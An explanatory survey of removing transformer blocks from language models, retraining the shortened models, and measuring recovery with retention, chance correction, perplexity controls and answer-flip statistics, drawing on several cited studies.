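# Recovering lost capability after removing blocks from a language model, and measuring the recovery

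## What happens when blocks are removed from a language model and it is retrained?

A large language model is a stack of near-identical transformer blocks (many papers call them "layers"), each passing its output to the next. A small model such as Llama-3.2-1B has 16 blocks, and Llama-2-70B has 80. Block removal, or depth pruning, deletes some of these blocks and connects the rest. The shortened model is smaller and faster but makes more mistakes, so engineers usually train it again to recover some of the lost capability. This is called recovery training, or healing when the training is short and takes little compute.

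In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) removed up to 40% of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. These 12-block models, which researchers fine-tuned for one language task at a time, kept up to 98% of their original performance after fine-tuning. Models that write out long answers have proved harder to repair. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that retraining restores scores on multiple-choice tests much more fully than it restores performance on mathematics and code.

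### Why anyone removes blocks

Each block has its own weights, its own share of the key-value cache (the stored record of earlier tokens that the model uses while generating) and its own share of the arithmetic. Deleting a block saves all three, as Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) note in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. Memory use falls roughly in proportion to the parameters removed. When Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, cut a model by a third, from 6.7 to 4.5 billion parameters, the GPU memory it needed for a short text also fell by a third, from 12.8 to 8.6 gigabytes. Generation also speeds up. The share of parameters removed is smaller than the share of blocks removed, because the vocabulary tables at the two ends of the model stay in place. When Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, deleted 16 of the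 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, 4.5 billion parameters remained.

Other ways of shrinking a model depend more on the hardware. Zeroing individual weights saves time only with special support for sparse matrices, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, often needs particular chips. Width pruning keeps every block but makes it narrower, which can leave matrices whose sizes GPUs handle inefficiently. A model with fewer blocks is still an ordinary transformer, so standard inference software can run it without changes, and an engineer can quantize it afterwards for a further saving.

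### Why a shortened model still runs, and why it runs badly

A block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. That vector is the hidden state. A block does not replace the hidden state; it computes an update and adds it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write this as

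$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the input to block $\ell$, $\theta^{(\ell)}$ stands for the block's weights and $f$ is the combined effect of its attention and feed-forward parts. Applying the equation $L$ times gives the output of the whole stack:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

The output is the embedded input plus one term per block, and deleting a block removes its term from the sum. Every hidden state has the same length, so the next block can take the deleted block's input as its own without any change to the code. If the terms were numerous and independent, losing one would hardly matter.

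They are not independent, since each block computes its term from the running total of all the terms before it. With block $\ell-1$ gone, block $\ell$ produces

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + f(x^{(\ell-1)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

When a block is removed, the next block receives $x^{(\ell-1)}$ instead of the $x^{(\ell)}$ it was trained on. The resulting error passes into every later block, which is why Gromov and colleagues expected removing an early block to do more harm than removing a late one. The damage is small only when the deleted block changed its input very little, so that $x^{(\ell)} \approx x^{(\ell-1)}$.

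Many blocks add little relative to the hidden state they receive. Most current models normalize the hidden state before each part of a block instead of after it, and Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed in *ShortGPT* that a block's input and output tend to be more alike under this design.

Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, give the size of the mismatch for a run of $n$ deleted blocks starting at $\ell^*$. The first surviving block after the cut should receive $x^{(\ell^*+n)}$ and instead receives $x^{(\ell^*)}$. The two differ by exactly the sum of the missing updates:

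$$\Delta = \sum_{k=\ell^*}^{\ell^*+n-1} f(x^{(k)}, \theta^{(k)})$$

They also tried to correct the mismatch without any training. They recorded the unpruned model's hidden states before and after the blocks to be removed, fitted one matrix by least squares to predict $\Delta$ from $x^{(\ell^*)}$, and inserted it where the blocks had been. Removing 7 of the 32 blocks of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its average accuracy on nine question-answering tests from 67.8% to 42.6%, and inserting the matrix raised it to 60.0%. On tests of this kind, a good part of the damage is therefore a shift that a single linear map can undo. None of the nine tests covers mathematics or code, so the result cannot be assumed to hold there.

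### From scoring the blocks to testing the result

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Run the unpruned model on a small sample of text, the calibration set, and give each block a score.
2. Delete the blocks that the score marks as least important.
3. Connect the output of the last block before each gap to the first block after it, and renumber the survivors so that the key-value cache still works.
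4. Retrain the shortened model.
5. Test it and the unpruned model on the same questions.

The first three steps take little compute. Kim and colleagues scored blocks on ten passages of 128 tokens each. When they ranked blocks by perplexity, using a thousand passages gave almost the same results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, and a lower value means better prediction of text. Deleting blocks just means building a new list without them.

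Three scoring rules recur in the literature. Block Influence comes from Men and colleagues, who define the score of block $i$ as

$$\text{BI}(i) = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_t\,\cos\big(x_t^{(i)},\, x_t^{(i+1)}\big), \qquad \cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Here $x_t^{(i)}$ is the hidden state entering block $i$ at token $t$, $x_t^{(i+1)}$ is the one leaving it, and the mean is over every token of every calibration text. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, so a block that leaves the direction of the hidden state unchanged scores zero, even if it changes the vector's length. The rule removes the blocks with the lowest scores first, whether or not they are adjacent. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which has 24 blocks, Dhoka and colleagues used it to remove block 6 and blocks 20 to 22, which left two places where previously separated blocks now connect.

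Gromov and colleagues look instead for one contiguous span. For a chosen number $n$ they compute the angular distance between the input to block $\ell$ and the input to block $\ell+n$:

$$d(x^{(\ell)}, x^{(\ell+n)}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)} \cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x_T^{(\ell)}\| \, \|x_T^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right)$$

The subscript $T$ marks the last token of the sequence, the only one whose hidden state depends on the whole text. The distance is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1/2 for perpendicular ones. The method averages this distance over many sequences, finds the starting point $\ell^*$ where it is smallest, and deletes blocks $\ell^*$ to $\ell^*+n-1$. For a single block, angular distance is nearly the same measure as Block Influence, since both depend on the same cosine. For longer spans, angular distance measures the combined effect of all $n$ blocks,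 while Block Influence only adds up their individual scores.

Removing blocks from the end backwards (reverse order) needs no scores. It rests on the finding that deep blocks resemble their neighbours more than shallow ones do. Gromov and colleagues keep the final block, so to remove eight blocks from a 32-block model, they delete blocks 24 to 31, counting from one. Men and colleagues found evidence for keeping it. Deleting only the last block of Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, and deleting just the feed-forward part of that block accounted for most of the rise. They suspect that this part works as a piece of the output classifier.

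Some groups measure the effect of removing blocks directly instead of using hidden states. Kim and colleagues delete each block in turn and record the perplexity. Sreenivas and colleagues delete whole spans of blocks and record accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It is less clear how much the choice of blocks matters after retraining. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that even a random choice can sometimes be competitive after retraining.

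### Kinds of recovery training

The common retraining method that needs the least compute is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the model's original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to each large one. With a rank of 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The added matrices don't slow the model down when it is in use. Kim and colleagues removed a fifth of a 7-billion-parameter model, then retrained it this way in about two hours on one GPU.

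QLoRA saves more memory by also storing the frozen weights in 4 bits. It let Gromov and colleagues run each of their experiments on a single 40-gigabyte GPU, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, usually on a modest set of prompts and answers. It needs far more memory than LoRA because the optimizer stores extra values for each weight it updates. One compromise is to fully tune only some of the blocks. Dhoka and colleagues compared LoRA on all blocks with full tuning of only the last three.

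Continued pretraining also updates all the weights, but it uses a large general corpus and the original task of predicting the next token. Kim and colleagues used SlimPajama, which has 627 billion tokens, and trained for six to twelve days on eight GPUs, depending on the model's size.

Distillation uses the unpruned model as a teacher and the pruned one as its student. Ordinary training on text supplies one correct next token at each position, whereas the teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Sreenivas and colleagues minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

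$$\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A cheaper form dispenses with the probabilities. The unpruned model writes answers to a set of prompts, and the pruned model then trains on those self-generated responses as on any other text. Shrestha and colleagues combine this with QLoRA, and Dhoka and colleagues with LoRA, after discarding answers that fail a check such as a correct final number.

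The budgets for all this differ by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

| Study | Recovery training | Blocks removed | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhoka and colleagues | LoRA, or full tuning of the last three blocks | 2 of 16 up to 7 of 28 | 1 to 4.48 million |
| Gromov and colleagues | QLoRA | a range of fractions | 164 or 328 million |
| Sreenivas and colleagues | distillation | 16 of 32 | 94 billion |
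| Kim and colleagues | continued pretraining | 6 to 26 of 32 | 37 to 271 billion |

The figure of 94 billion excludes the roughly 100 billion tokens that Sreenivas and colleagues first used to adjust the teacher to their own corpus, because they had no access to Llama 3.1's training data. Saying that a model "recovered" means little without stating the token budget. In the table, the models with larger budgets had also been cut more heavily.

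### The tests that recur

Six benchmarks appear again and again in this literature:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions with four options, on school, university and professional subjects.
- HellaSwag: a choice among four continuations of an everyday scene, as a test of common sense.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics word problems, marked on the final number.
- HumanEval+: Python functions to complete from a signature and a description, which the evaluator runs against tests.
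- MBPP+: short Python programs to write from a description in plain language, also run against tests.
- XSUM: news articles to summarize in a single sentence.

MMLU and HellaSwag normally use likelihood scoring. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and selects the highest, so the model generates no text, and random guessing scores 25%. The other four tests use generative scoring, in which the model produces its answer token by token. Guessing scores close to zero on GSM8K and the two programming tests, because one wrong digit or unclosed bracket can make an otherwise correct solution fail.

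## How is recovery measured, and when does the measure mislead?

A recovery figure compares up to three models: the unpruned one, the shortened one before retraining, and the shortened one after it. Write their scores on a test as $s_0$, $s_p$ and $s_h$ (h for healed). Most papers give the retention,

$$r = \frac{s_h}{s_0}$$

or the same ratio with $s_p$ on top, for a model without retraining. Retention takes no account of how many points a model could get by guessing, or of how many points block removal never took away. Chance-corrected retention deals with guessing by subtracting the guessing score $\kappa$ from both models:

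$$r^{\text{cc}} = \frac{s_h - \kappa}{s_0 - \kappa}$$

For a test with four options $\kappa$ is 0.25, and for GSM8K it is effectively 0. The share of loss recovered counts only the points that retraining brought back:

$$q = \frac{s_h - s_p}{s_0 - s_p}$$

It needs no correction for guessing, because $\kappa$ cancels.

### One result, three percentages

Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the small models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned, scores 0.58 on MMLU before pruning. It retains 57% of that score with seven of its 28 blocks removed, and 67% after recovery training on a million tokens.

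| Measure | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 0.33 | about 0.39 |
| Retention | 57% | 67% |
| Chance-corrected retention | 24% | 42% |
| Share of loss recovered | 0% | 23% |

Dhoka and colleagues report the unpruned model's accuracy of 0.58, both retention figures and the 24%. The other numbers are calculated from those. The pruned and retrained models' accuracies are $0.58 \times 0.57$ and $0.58 \times 0.67$, the 42% is $(0.39-0.25)/(0.58-0.25)$, and the 23% is $(0.67-0.57)/(1-0.57)$. The test had 300 questions, so the unpruned model answered about 174 correctly, the pruned one 99 and the retrained one 117. At 67% retention, the retrained model therefore answered about 17 more questions correctly than the pruned model and about 57 fewer than the unpruned one.

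Retention can look respectable even when a model is only guessing, because it is then $\kappa/s_0$, the chance score divided by the unpruned score. On MMLU, this is 43% for Qwen and 78% for Llama-3.2-1B, whose unpruned score in the same study is only 0.32. Llama's retention after losing two blocks was 76%, so the pruned model did no better than chance.

The floor also distorts comparisons between kinds of test. Shrestha and colleagues report that one retrained Llama keeps nearly 90% of its score on multiple-choice tests and 63.4% on generative ones. The multiple-choice average includes PIQA (a test of everyday physical common sense) and WinoGrande, whose questions have only two options. Suppose a model scores 0.75 before pruning and keeps 90% of that score. Its chance-corrected retention is 85% if the test has four options and 70% if it has two. The floor therefore accounts for part of the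 gap between 90% and 63.4%, though probably not all of it.

Chance-corrected retention becomes unstable when the unpruned model scores close to chance. In one run, Llama's MMLU retention after retraining was 1.15, at an accuracy of about 0.37. Correcting for chance raises that retention to roughly 170%, although the retrained model beat the unpruned one by only about 14 questions out of 300. The share of loss recovered becomes unstable when removal does so little damage that $s_0 - s_p$ is tiny. If removal reduces the model to chance, this share equals the chance-corrected retention.

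### Averages over several tests, and retention above 1

Studies that cover several capabilities have to combine the ratios somehow. Dhoka and colleagues, who tested six, use the capped mean retention and the worst-case retention:

$$\bar r^{\,\text{cap}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \min(r_c, 1), \qquad r^{\min} = \min_{c \in C} r_c$$

where $C$ is the set of capabilities and $r_c$ the retention on capability $c$.

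The experimenters cap the ratios because retention can exceed 1. Their highest value is 2.02, for structured output on Llama-3.2-1B. That test asks for a JSON object (a standard text format for data) that follows a given schema. The unpruned model succeeded on 32% of the prompts and the retrained one on about 65%. The retrained model did better because the experimenters kept only the self-generated responses that followed the schema, so it trained on better examples than its teacher usually produced. The excess over 1 is new learning rather than recovery, because the original model never had this skill to that degree.

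Without the cap, a retention above 1 can offset a loss elsewhere. In the run that reached 2.02, the other five retentions were 0.90 for function calling (choosing a software tool and filling in its arguments), 0.66 for instruction following, 0.43 for mathematics, 0.99 for safety refusals and 1.09 for MMLU. The uncapped mean of the six is 1.02, which looks like complete recovery. The capped mean is 0.83, and the worst case is 0.43.

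Even the capped mean can improve while the weakest capability stays the same, so both the mean and the weakest capability's retention are needed. Both are based on ratios to unpruned accuracy, so a gain in either sounds larger than the gain in accuracy. Llama's unpruned accuracy on GSM8K was 0.475, so a rise of 0.17 in mathematics retention is a rise of only 0.08 in accuracy.

### Perplexity

Perplexity has no guessing floor of 25%, and it registers small changes that a 300-question test would miss. It is harder to compare across models, though, because it is an average per token and models cut text into tokens differently. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, each of them harder to predict. Gromov and colleagues therefore work with the average next-token loss $L$ (the logarithm of perplexity) and divide it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size $V$:

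$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L}{\log V}$$

A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of $\log V$, so dividing the loss by $\log V$ gives it a score of 1 whatever its vocabulary size. A perfect predictor scores 0. A loss of 2.5 becomes 0.24 with a vocabulary of 32,000 and 0.21 with one of 150,000. This adjustment doesn't account for how much text each token covers, but loss per byte does. Neither is needed when comparing a pruned model with its own original, because the two share a vocabulary.

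Perplexity also depends on details of the test set-up. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the unpruned Qwen3-8B has a perplexity of 12.1 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in the main pruning experiments, but 23.5 in the fine-tuning experiment. The main experiments used windows of 512 tokens, while the fine-tuning experiment trained on sequences of 128 tokens and tested on 50 sequences. The shorter context probably accounts for much of the difference. Comparing perplexities across papers can therefore mislead, because differences in set-up can change perplexity by more than removing several blocks does.

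The more serious problem is that recovery training nearly always lowers perplexity on text resembling the training text, even when there is no damage to repair. To measure this, Garcia removed one or three of Qwen3-8B's 36 blocks, trained LoRA matrices for 200 steps on the training set of WikiText-2, and tested on its test set. Garcia then gave the unpruned model the same training.

| Blocks removed | Perplexity before LoRA | Perplexity after LoRA | Net recovery |
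|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 17.3 | – |
| 1 | 24.2 | 17.6 | 60% |
| 3 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 48% |

Without the first row, the result would look miraculous. The model with three blocks missing ends at 19.0, well below the original's 23.5, and a naive share of loss recovered comes to 236%. But LoRA alone took the unpruned model from 23.5 to 17.3, so most of the fall was adaptation to Wikipedia prose. Net recovery compares the gap between pruned and unpruned models after training with the gap before it:

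$$q_{\text{net}} = 1 - \frac{P_h - P_{0,h}}{P_p - P_0}$$

where $P_0$ and $P_{0,h}$ are the unpruned model's perplexities before and after the training, and $P_p$ and $P_h$ are the pruned model's. For three blocks the gap shrinks from 3.3 to 1.7, which gives 48%. For one block it shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3. Those rounded figures give 57% where Garcia reports 60%, a reminder of how little damage there was to measure.

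Even the corrected figures may overstate how much the training recovered. Adaptation lowered all the perplexities by about a quarter, which by itself shrinks the difference between any two of them. The model with three blocks removed had a perplexity 14% higher than the original's before training and 10% higher after it. Computing net recovery from the losses instead of the perplexities gives roughly 29% for three blocks and 41% for one. The experiment was also small, with at most 25,600 training tokens. The control is needed regardless of these limitations.

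The same control can show that the training itself did harm. Garcia also ran 100 steps of full fine-tuning on GPT-2-Medium, with and without one of its 24 blocks. Perplexity rose from 20.17 to 22.07 in the shortened model and from 19.19 to 20.82 in the intact one. Without the second result, the first would suggest that fine-tuning could not repair the damage from removing the block.

Good perplexity is also weak evidence that a model has kept a particular ability. Removing one block from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by only 2.5% in the main experiments, but accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model must produce the last word of a passage, fell from 0.662 to 0.496. The two kinds of measure can still diverge after retraining. Gromov and colleagues found that the loss of their retrained models rose slowly and smoothly as they removed more blocks, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed to the level of guessing.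 For Llama-2-70B, accuracy collapsed when 40% to 50% of the blocks had been removed, while the loss kept rising gradually up to at least 80%.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Likelihood scoring and generative scoring ask different things of a damaged model. In symbols, likelihood scoring picks

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{j} \log p(a_j \mid x, a_{<j})$$

where $A$ is the list of answers to the question $x$ and $a_j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer $a$. Many evaluators also divide the sum by the answer's length. Only the order of the candidates counts. A pruned model may put most of its probability on nonsense and still get the point, provided the right option is slightly less improbable than the wrong ones. And since the evaluator supplies the text, the model never has to continue from a mistake of its own.

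A loss too small to change how a model ranks four multiple-choice options can still greatly lower its score when it has to write out a solution. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early error can spoil everything after it. Suppose a solution needs 100 tokens that all have to be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time completes about 90% of such solutions, while a model that does so 99% of the time completes about 37%. This arithmetic exaggerates the effect, because real solutions tolerate some variation in wording.

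In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared scoring methods on the same models and questions, which separates the effect of scoring from that of subject matter. They removed blocks at different depths from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without retraining, and scored each shortened model on MMLU under three protocols. One used the likelihood of the answer options, another used the likelihood of a continuation of the text, and the third let the model write freely until it reached a final answer. Under both likelihood protocols, only the removal of the earliest blocks did much damage. When the model had to write, removing middle and deep blocks also caused substantial drops. They conclude that likelihood scoring substantially underestimates how fragile a compressed model is.

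An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. Gromov and colleagues asked pruned versions of Llama-2-70B to write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy held up over a wide range of cuts, much as it had without the written reasoning. Scores on HellaSwag, a likelihood test, fell from the first cut. The contradiction is weaker than it seems because the unpruned model scored only about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning, against 69% without it, and so had less accuracy to lose. The subject of a test clearly matters as well as the scoring, since Shrestha and colleagues found arithmetic errors even where the model had to supply only a single token.

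Generative scores can also mislead because a program has to find the answer in the text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) took one uncompressed model's GSM8K outputs and changed only the filter that extracts the final number. Accuracy went from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same outputs. This was one model on one task, but a pruned model that still calculates correctly and no longer marks its final answer clearly would, under the stricter filter, appear unable to do mathematics. A short recovery run that restored the answer format would then appear to restore mathematical ability. Publishing the raw outputs lets others check for this.

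### Answers that change while accuracy does not

Two models can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a flip. With $n_{r \to w}$ and $n_{w \to r}$ for the two counts and $N$ for the number of questions,

$$\text{flips} = \frac{n_{r \to w} + n_{w \to r}}{N}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_{w \to r} - n_{r \to w}}{N}$$

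If as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, however many change. The definition ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the figure for MMLU by a further 43%.

Most of their experiments concern quantization, but they also removed blocks from the end of Llama-2-13B. MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, while flips rose almost in proportion to the number of blocks removed. The model thus changes steadily even while its accuracy stays flat, though authors often read flat accuracy as proof that the missing blocks were redundant.

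About as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which is surprising because a four-option test has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. Wrong answers tend to have small margins, so small disturbances change them more easily. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. By chance, at least about a third of the changed wrong answers become correct, which roughly offsets the losses.

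Perplexity can also hide changes. It depends on the average log-probability, which stays the same if compression raises the log-probability of some tokens and lowers that of others by the same total amount. In tests of open-ended conversation, quantized models with many flips (answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right) did worse than the originals.

*Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (2021) used an early form of this idea, measuring how closely compressed BERT models matched the original's labels and probabilities. Singh later collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline for which answers to individual questions were available. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The typical share of changed answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy.

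Singh also works out how many questions it takes to support a claim that two models are equivalent. A failure to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small test finds nothing. The experimenter has to name a margin $m$ in advance and show that the true difference lies inside it. If the two models disagree on a fraction $p_d$ of the questions and are in truth equally accurate, the number needed is

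$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where the two constants set a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of detecting it. For MMLU the typical disagreement was 14%, so a margin of two points takes 2,164 questions and a margin of one point 8,656. With 300 questions, as in the Qwen example above, the smallest margin anyone could defend is about five points. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none that stated a margin in advance.

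Counting changed answers requires access to both models. Published reports more often give a Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output probabilities, and Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined how to read such a number. Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, some with blocks removed, the fraction of positions where the model's preferred next token changed was close to the total variation,

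$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{v}\left|P_i^{\text{orig}}(v) - P_i^{\text{copy}}(v)\right|$$

Here $P_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $P_i^{\text{copy}}$ are the two models' probabilities at position $i$, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $K$ is the number of positions. The median ratio of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05. Kullback–Leibler divergence did well within one model and one body of text, but across different models and bodies of text it ranked 10.8% of pairs of copies in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

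Neither divergence nor the rate of changed tokens measures quality. On Gemma-3-4B, two pruning methods had the same divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of changed tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models and warns against assuming that the relation holds for them. Retraining is meant to change answers, so a changed answer may reflect damage, repair or the influence of new data. Changed answers matter most when the pruned model has to replace the original without anyone noticing. If the aim is a capable small model, a change from a wrong answer to a correct one is not a problem.

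### Controls for a recovery study

The most informative control, used in Garcia's table, is to train the unpruned model on the same data, for the same number of steps and with the same trainable matrices. This control applies to accuracy as much as to perplexity. If the unpruned Llama had been trained on the same filtered JSON examples, its structured-output score might well have passed 0.32 too, and that higher score would be the fair denominator for the 2.02 ratio.

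Methods should be compared at the same total token count, including tokens used outside the final training run. If one method runs trial fine-tunings to choose its data mixture, the other method should get the same number of tokens as extra training, a comparison that Dhoka and colleagues make. Reports should also state which tokens they count. Dhoka and colleagues count both prompt and answer tokens, though only answer tokens contribute to the loss, and at their largest budget the model goes through every data set at least one and a half times. A budget of 4.48 million tokens therefore contains considerably less than 4.48 million tokens of distinct answer text to learn from.

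Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. In the same study, capped mean retention had a standard deviation of up to 0.022 across seeds, so a gain of 0.02 from a single run could be due to chance. The usual significance test resamples the test questions and treats the trained model as fixed. Dhoka and colleagues also ran a stricter version that resamples the seeds first. Four improvements in worst-case retention over an even data mixture passed the usual test, but only one passed the stricter test, which is coarse because it has only three seeds to resample. The calibration text should be varied too, at least for methods that use it to choose blocks. In Singh's comparison of two quantization methods, drawing a different calibration sample from the same source reversed their order in five of eight cases.

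Some test tasks should be unlike the recovery data. Dhoka and colleagues take the mathematics part of their recovery data from the GSM8K training questions and measure mathematics on the GSM8K test questions. They acknowledge that this may overstate recovery on other mathematics. A model can relearn how to set out a grade-school word problem without regaining the arithmetic or algebra that a different exam would require. Testing on a second benchmark, absent from the recovery data, would help show whether the model has regained these broader skills.

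Finally, a study needs a baseline of the same size as the pruned model. Retention compares the pruned model with its larger parent, and 80% may be excellent or poor depending on how well other models with the same number of parameters can perform. *Small LLMs* (2026) trains such a baseline from random weights. When both models are trained on the same number of tokens, the pruned one consistently performs better, by a margin that narrows as pruning removes more of the parent. This comparison leaves out the tokens used to pretrain the parent, while a stricter one trains the baseline on that many additional tokens. The first suits an engineer who already has the large model, and the second suits a laboratory deciding whether to train a large model in order to prune it.

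## What is lost if nothing is retrained?

A language model with a quarter of its blocks removed can score almost as well as before on MMLU and still fail nearly every grade-school mathematics problem. Early studies used mainly multiple-choice tests, so researchers noticed the high MMLU scores first.

### Early results from ShortGPT

In 2024, Men and colleagues used Block Influence to remove about a quarter of the blocks from four models and tested the shortened models without retraining them.

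| Model | Blocks removed | MMLU, before and after | XSUM, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9 of 32 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 of 40 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 9 of 32 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 10 of 40 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The shortened models kept 85% to 92% of their original scores, averaged over 13 tests. Llama-2-13B lost only 0.3 points on MMLU, although the paper's introduction reports a larger drop, to 52.2. Men and colleagues took these results as evidence that large models contain many redundant blocks.

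Some of the points in that average can be earned by guessing, so they were never at risk from pruning. The unpruned Llama-2-7B scored no better than chance on two of the tests, with 33.0% on CMNLI, a Chinese test with three possible answers, and 50.0% on WSC, which has two. On HellaSwag, Llama-2-7B retained 74% of its score, or 61% after correction for chance. The MMLU result is more robust, with 93% retained after the same correction.

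Summarization scores on XSUM, however, fell to almost nothing in both 7-billion-parameter models. Men and colleagues listed this as an unexplained limitation, but suspected that errors accumulate as a model generates text and that larger models are less affected by them. They also replaced the removed blocks in Llama-2-7B with small feed-forward modules and trained the result on 50 billion tokens, which raised its XSUM score only to 4.9.

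Rising perplexity was another warning sign. Removing nine blocks from a quantized copy of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 43%. In *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026) later applied the ShortGPT method to the original Llama-2-7B and measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. Perplexity rose from 7.3 to 10.3 with 10% of the blocks removed, to 27.9 with 30% and to 1,326 with 50%.

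None of the 13 tests covered mathematics, code, function calling or refusals. The claim of redundancy rested mostly on multiple-choice tasks.

### Six capabilities in four small models

Dhoka and colleagues filled most of those gaps, though they did not test code. They pruned instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2-1B, Llama-3.2-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have between 1.2 and 1.7 billion parameters. To compute Block Influence, they ran each model on 126 answers it had generated. They left the first token out of the average because attention heads tend to concentrate on it whatever it is. They never removed the first block.

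Dhoka and colleagues removed between 12.5% and 25% of each model's blocks, choosing the share separately for each model so that the cut did damage but left some capability to measure. For example, they removed two of Llama's 16 blocks because removing four had pushed five of the six capabilities down to the level of guessing. Since the share varied, the experiment shows which capabilities break first within a model, but not which model family best withstands the removal of blocks.

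Five of the six tests require the model to write an answer, while the knowledge test, MMLU, uses likelihood scoring. The structured-output, function-calling and mathematics tests were described earlier. The instruction-following test, IFEval, is a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a required format. The safety test, XSTest, has 100 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones that it should answer. Its score is the average of the two success rates, so a model that refuses every prompt or none of them gets 0.5.

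The table shows retention before any recovery training. Random guessing would score about zero on the first four capabilities, so correcting for chance changes only the retention figures for safety and knowledge.

| Capability | Llama (2 of 16 removed) | Qwen (7 of 28) | SmolLM2 (4 of 24) | OLMo (2 of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
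| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Safety | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Safety, chance-corrected | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge, chance-corrected | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Function calling and mathematics collapse in every family. OLMo, the best of the four at GSM8K, solved about 124 of the 200 problems before pruning and two or three afterwards.

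In Llama and Qwen, most of the failures in function calling and structured output were syntax errors. Llama produced parsable JSON for 10% of the structured-output prompts and a parsable function call for 6% of the function-calling prompts. The figures for Qwen were 16% and 0%. A call that the grader cannot parse scores zero even if the model picked the right tool, so these results don't show whether the models also lost the ability to choose a tool. Broken syntax is a less likely explanation for the failures in mathematics, where the grader needs only a final number, though the model must still finish its solution to give one.

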